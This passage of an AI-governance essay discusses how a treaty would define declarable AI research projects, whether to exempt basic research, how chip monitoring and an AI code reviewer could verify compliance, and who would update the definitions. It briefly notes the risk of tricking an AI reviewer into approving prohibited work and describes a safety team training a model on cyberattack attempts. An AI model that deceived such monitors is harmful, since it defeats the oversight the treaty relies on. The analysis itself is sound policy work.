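The start-up's figure assumes a million attempts of up to 8,192 tokens each. It leaves out the pretraining of the open model, which someone else did.

The phone maker would clearly have to declare its project, but other governments would learn little about frontier AI from the declaration. Method (c) doesn't apply, since the teacher model is not on the frontier list. The project still qualifies because the smaller model learns to predict a trillion tokens of text. The parties could exempt models trained from unlisted teachers, but then any company could add a small teacher to a large pretraining run and call it compression.

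### The four disputed projects

One company might reasonably leave out the **attention code** because faster code is not on the list, while another might declare it because the test trains a language model on text and exceeds the minimum. The treaty could exclude runs in which the developer measures only speed, since the engineer knows in advance whether that is the case.

That exclusion would leave the speed gain undeclared, but other governments could still learn of it from the company's next large run if the form asked for chip-hours as well as operations. For example, a run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s might take 4.3 million chip-hours instead of 5.8 million.

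For the **robot arm**, the company would probably rely on the exclusion for robot control. But its model also writes plans in ordinary language, which another company might not regard as control. The exclusion would be clearer if it covered only models whose sole output is movements. The company would then have to declare this project, but not a model that only moved the arm.

The **safety team** wants to know how well a frontier model could carry out a cyberattack if someone trained it for that purpose. It therefore trains a copy on 2.5 million scored attempts. The team would call this testing, with some justification. Scher expects that tests of a model's ability to do AI research will include fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. MIRI's draft would also let its technical body exempt safety evaluations from the limits on training.

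The treaty should exempt tests from declaration only if they leave the model's weights unchanged. Under this rule, the team would declare its training run and give safety as the purpose. A broader exemption would cover training that makes a model more capable, whatever the team does with the copy afterward.

The **overnight agents** are the hardest case. Each of their 40 ideas takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the minimum, but together they exceed it. A researcher who gave the agents a single instruction might count the night's work as one project, while her colleague might count 40 because the ideas are unrelated.

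The treaty could treat everything agents do on one instruction as a single project, but the researcher could then split the work across 40 instructions. It could instead add up all the runs a research team carries out in a month. A company would find it harder to divide its staff into new teams than to divide a list of experiments. But nearly every team at a frontier company would then have to declare something each month, and the declarations would contain less information about any particular line of research. Better wording would largely settle the other three disputes, but "project" will probably remain somewhat vague.

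### Excluding basic research

The Additional Protocol exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research", and universities would probably ask for the same exemption in an AI treaty. The IAEA made the phrase workable by asking whether a project would have a direct application if it succeeded. This question is easier to answer for nuclear research than for AI research because a lot of engineering separates a measurement in a physics laboratory from a working enrichment plant.

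The path is much shorter in AI. If the student publishes her optimizer with its code, a company can try it in its training program the same day. There is little good data on how long new methods usually take to reach products. Scher suggests that the open-source community may be several months behind the frontier, which is a different gap but also a short one.

The IAEA's question therefore gives different results depending on how an official reads it. Hardly any AI research is basic if the official asks what a method could be used for, but a great deal of it is if the official asks what the researchers intended. Kaplan's work on scaling laws, for example, would be exempt only on the second reading.

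Most of the people the exemption is meant to protect don't need it. The student and the university group are already below the minimum, and a mathematician who proves a theorem about optimizers has nothing to declare because she trains no model. The exemption would mainly help laboratories whose projects exceed 10^22 FLOP. A frontier company could train 300 models to find out how neural networks learn, call the work basic research, and use the results to plan its next product.

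Academics with access to public supercomputers have a better argument. A national computing center that used 10^23 FLOP to pretrain an open model, purely to study how models memorize text, would have to declare the project even if only other scientists cared about the results. More academic work would also cross the threshold over time. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Barnett found, a type of project that takes 10^21 FLOP today would take 10^22 in two and a half years.

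The treaty should still leave the exemption out, because the center only has to fill in a form, and the parties can raise the minimum if too many universities exceed it. The case for an exemption would be stronger under a ban, since a declaration would leave scientists free to do the work and publish it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft, Scher (2025) notes that it is still unclear how far the US Constitution allows the government to ban research or its publication. He cites court cases about a hydrogen bomb article and encryption code, but neither case settled the question.

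### What chip activity can show

In his 2026 paper on verification, Scher considers software that would classify what AI chips are doing from signs such as their power use and memory traffic. He concludes that such software could recognize restricted research more easily under some treaty definitions than others. If a treaty prohibited all new training, the software would only have to distinguish training from the use of finished models. Scher expects most realistic definitions to be harder for the software to apply.

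The illustrative clause would be one of the harder ones:

- **The compute minimum** is fairly easy to check. Inspectors who know how many chips a laboratory used, and for how long, can estimate the number of operations.
- **Training at separate sites** requires the sites to exchange data, so inspectors could look for it in network traffic.
- **Training on scored attempts** looks partly like ordinary use, because the model spends much of the time generating text.
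- **Training on a listed model's output** looks like any other training on text. The chips do the same arithmetic whoever wrote the words.
- **The limit to general-purpose models** is also hard to check, because a protein model can have much the same network design as a language model.

Outsiders therefore mostly can't see the details that exempt harmless work. A rule that covered all training above 10^22 FLOP would be easier to check, but it would require declarations from weather agencies and protein laboratories. The more precise clause is still better for a declaration, because inspectors who noticed a large undeclared run could ask for an explanation, and a weather agency could show them its code.

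Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify chip activity from power use alone, but more feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code and learn what each kind of work looks like.

The AI code reviewer proposed in Scher's 2026 paper could also read experiment logs and research documents. It could report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see the company's secrets. The treaty's wording would determine how hard the reviewer's task was. The reviewer could usually tell from the code whether a program trains a model using scores given to the model's own attempts, which is easier than judging whether an algorithm is "novel". But the code alone would not show whether a company knew who had written the text it bought.

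Some problems would remain however the definition was worded. Scher notes that inspectors would have to confirm that every required review took place and that nobody could trick the reviewer into approving prohibited work.

He also proposes that high-risk organizations register their research plans before they start. The illustrative clause would require a plan to state only the method, the type of data and the maximum compute, not the likely effects of the research. The IAEA's model protocol is a loose precedent, since it requires states to declare their general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research. An AI laboratory could not plan that far ahead, but could register a project when it reserved the chips.

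According to Scher, registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and make it harder for violators to claim that they had misunderstood the rules. The robot maker, for example, could describe its project and ask whether it was exempt. If the answer was yes, nobody could later accuse the company of concealment for relying on that answer.

### Who would interpret and update the definition

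MIRI's draft gives this task to a Research Controls division within its technical body. Each party sends a representative. Researchers, organizations and governments can ask the division whether the restrictions cover a particular kind of work, and the division can clarify or change the categories. Scher and colleagues compare its role to that of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which sets the boundaries of nuclear secrecy.

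The draft also requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in related fields and explains the categories to them. Under a declaration treaty, the robot maker could ask its national agency first, and the agency could refer difficult questions to the division. The division should publish its answers, without naming the company, because a robot maker in another country might otherwise receive a different answer.

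The power to change the categories is more controversial than the power to explain them. AI methods change so quickly that a fixed list could soon miss important work, but governments want to know what they are agreeing to. Suppose a state signs the illustrative clause and the division later decides that amino acid sequences count as "human language". The state's biotechnology companies would then have to declare their protein models, although its parliament had approved a treaty about language and code.

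MIRI's draft is very flexible. The 30-day emergency power to change compute thresholds also applies to the boundaries of restricted research, and at first only the United States and China, as the Executive Council, would decide whether to keep such a change. Other countries would be represented in the division but have no vote on the council, so their obligations could change without their consent.

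The procedure for routine changes is less clear. Article VIII refers to the process in Article III, but Article III does not list Article VIII among the provisions for which the technical body may propose new technical definitions.

The Additional Protocol's drafters faced a similar choice over its two annexes, which list nuclear activities and equipment that states must report. *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) reports that some governments wanted the IAEA's General Conference to confirm any change, while others thought this would cause unnecessary delay. The drafters left the decision to the agency's board, advised by an expert group. Any member state may join the group, even without a seat on the board, according to *Virtual Report Rollout* from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

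The procedure is fairly simple, but nobody used it in the protocol's first 25 years. Mayhew points out that some entries no longer match current technology. One defines reactor pumps by an American engineering standard that has since been revised. Another, on reprocessing, focuses on an established chemical process and leaves out equipment for some newer methods. Mayhew recommends regular reviews, partly because the first use of a long-neglected procedure could itself become a political act.

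An AI treaty could not go 25 years without an update, since its list of frontier models would be out of date within months. Frequent updates might even help, because governments would get used to approving small technical changes.

MIRI's draft also contains a whitelist of approved techniques, the only ones that training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use. In a declaration, laboratories could similarly answer whether a project uses any method not on the list. This would cover new methods without an amendment, and laboratories would not have to describe them. But the list would have to include every known optimizer, network design and way of preparing data. Since laboratories constantly make small changes to all of these, most would probably answer "yes" for every project.

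A better compromise would be to split the definition between the treaty and an annex. The four methods, the exclusions and the limit to general-purpose models would be in the main text and could change only with the parties' consent. The numbers and the list of frontier models would be in the annex, which the division could change with a few months' notice, but only within limits set by the treaty. For example, it could set the compute minimum anywhere between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. The division could also interpret the four methods, but not add a fifth, and any government could appeal an interpretation to the parties as a whole.

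Under this arrangement, an important new method could go undeclared for a year or more while governments negotiated an amendment. MIRI wants emergency powers because such a delay could be dangerous under a ban. Under a treaty that only requires declaration, nobody needs permission to use the method, so the delay would only mean other governments found out about it later.
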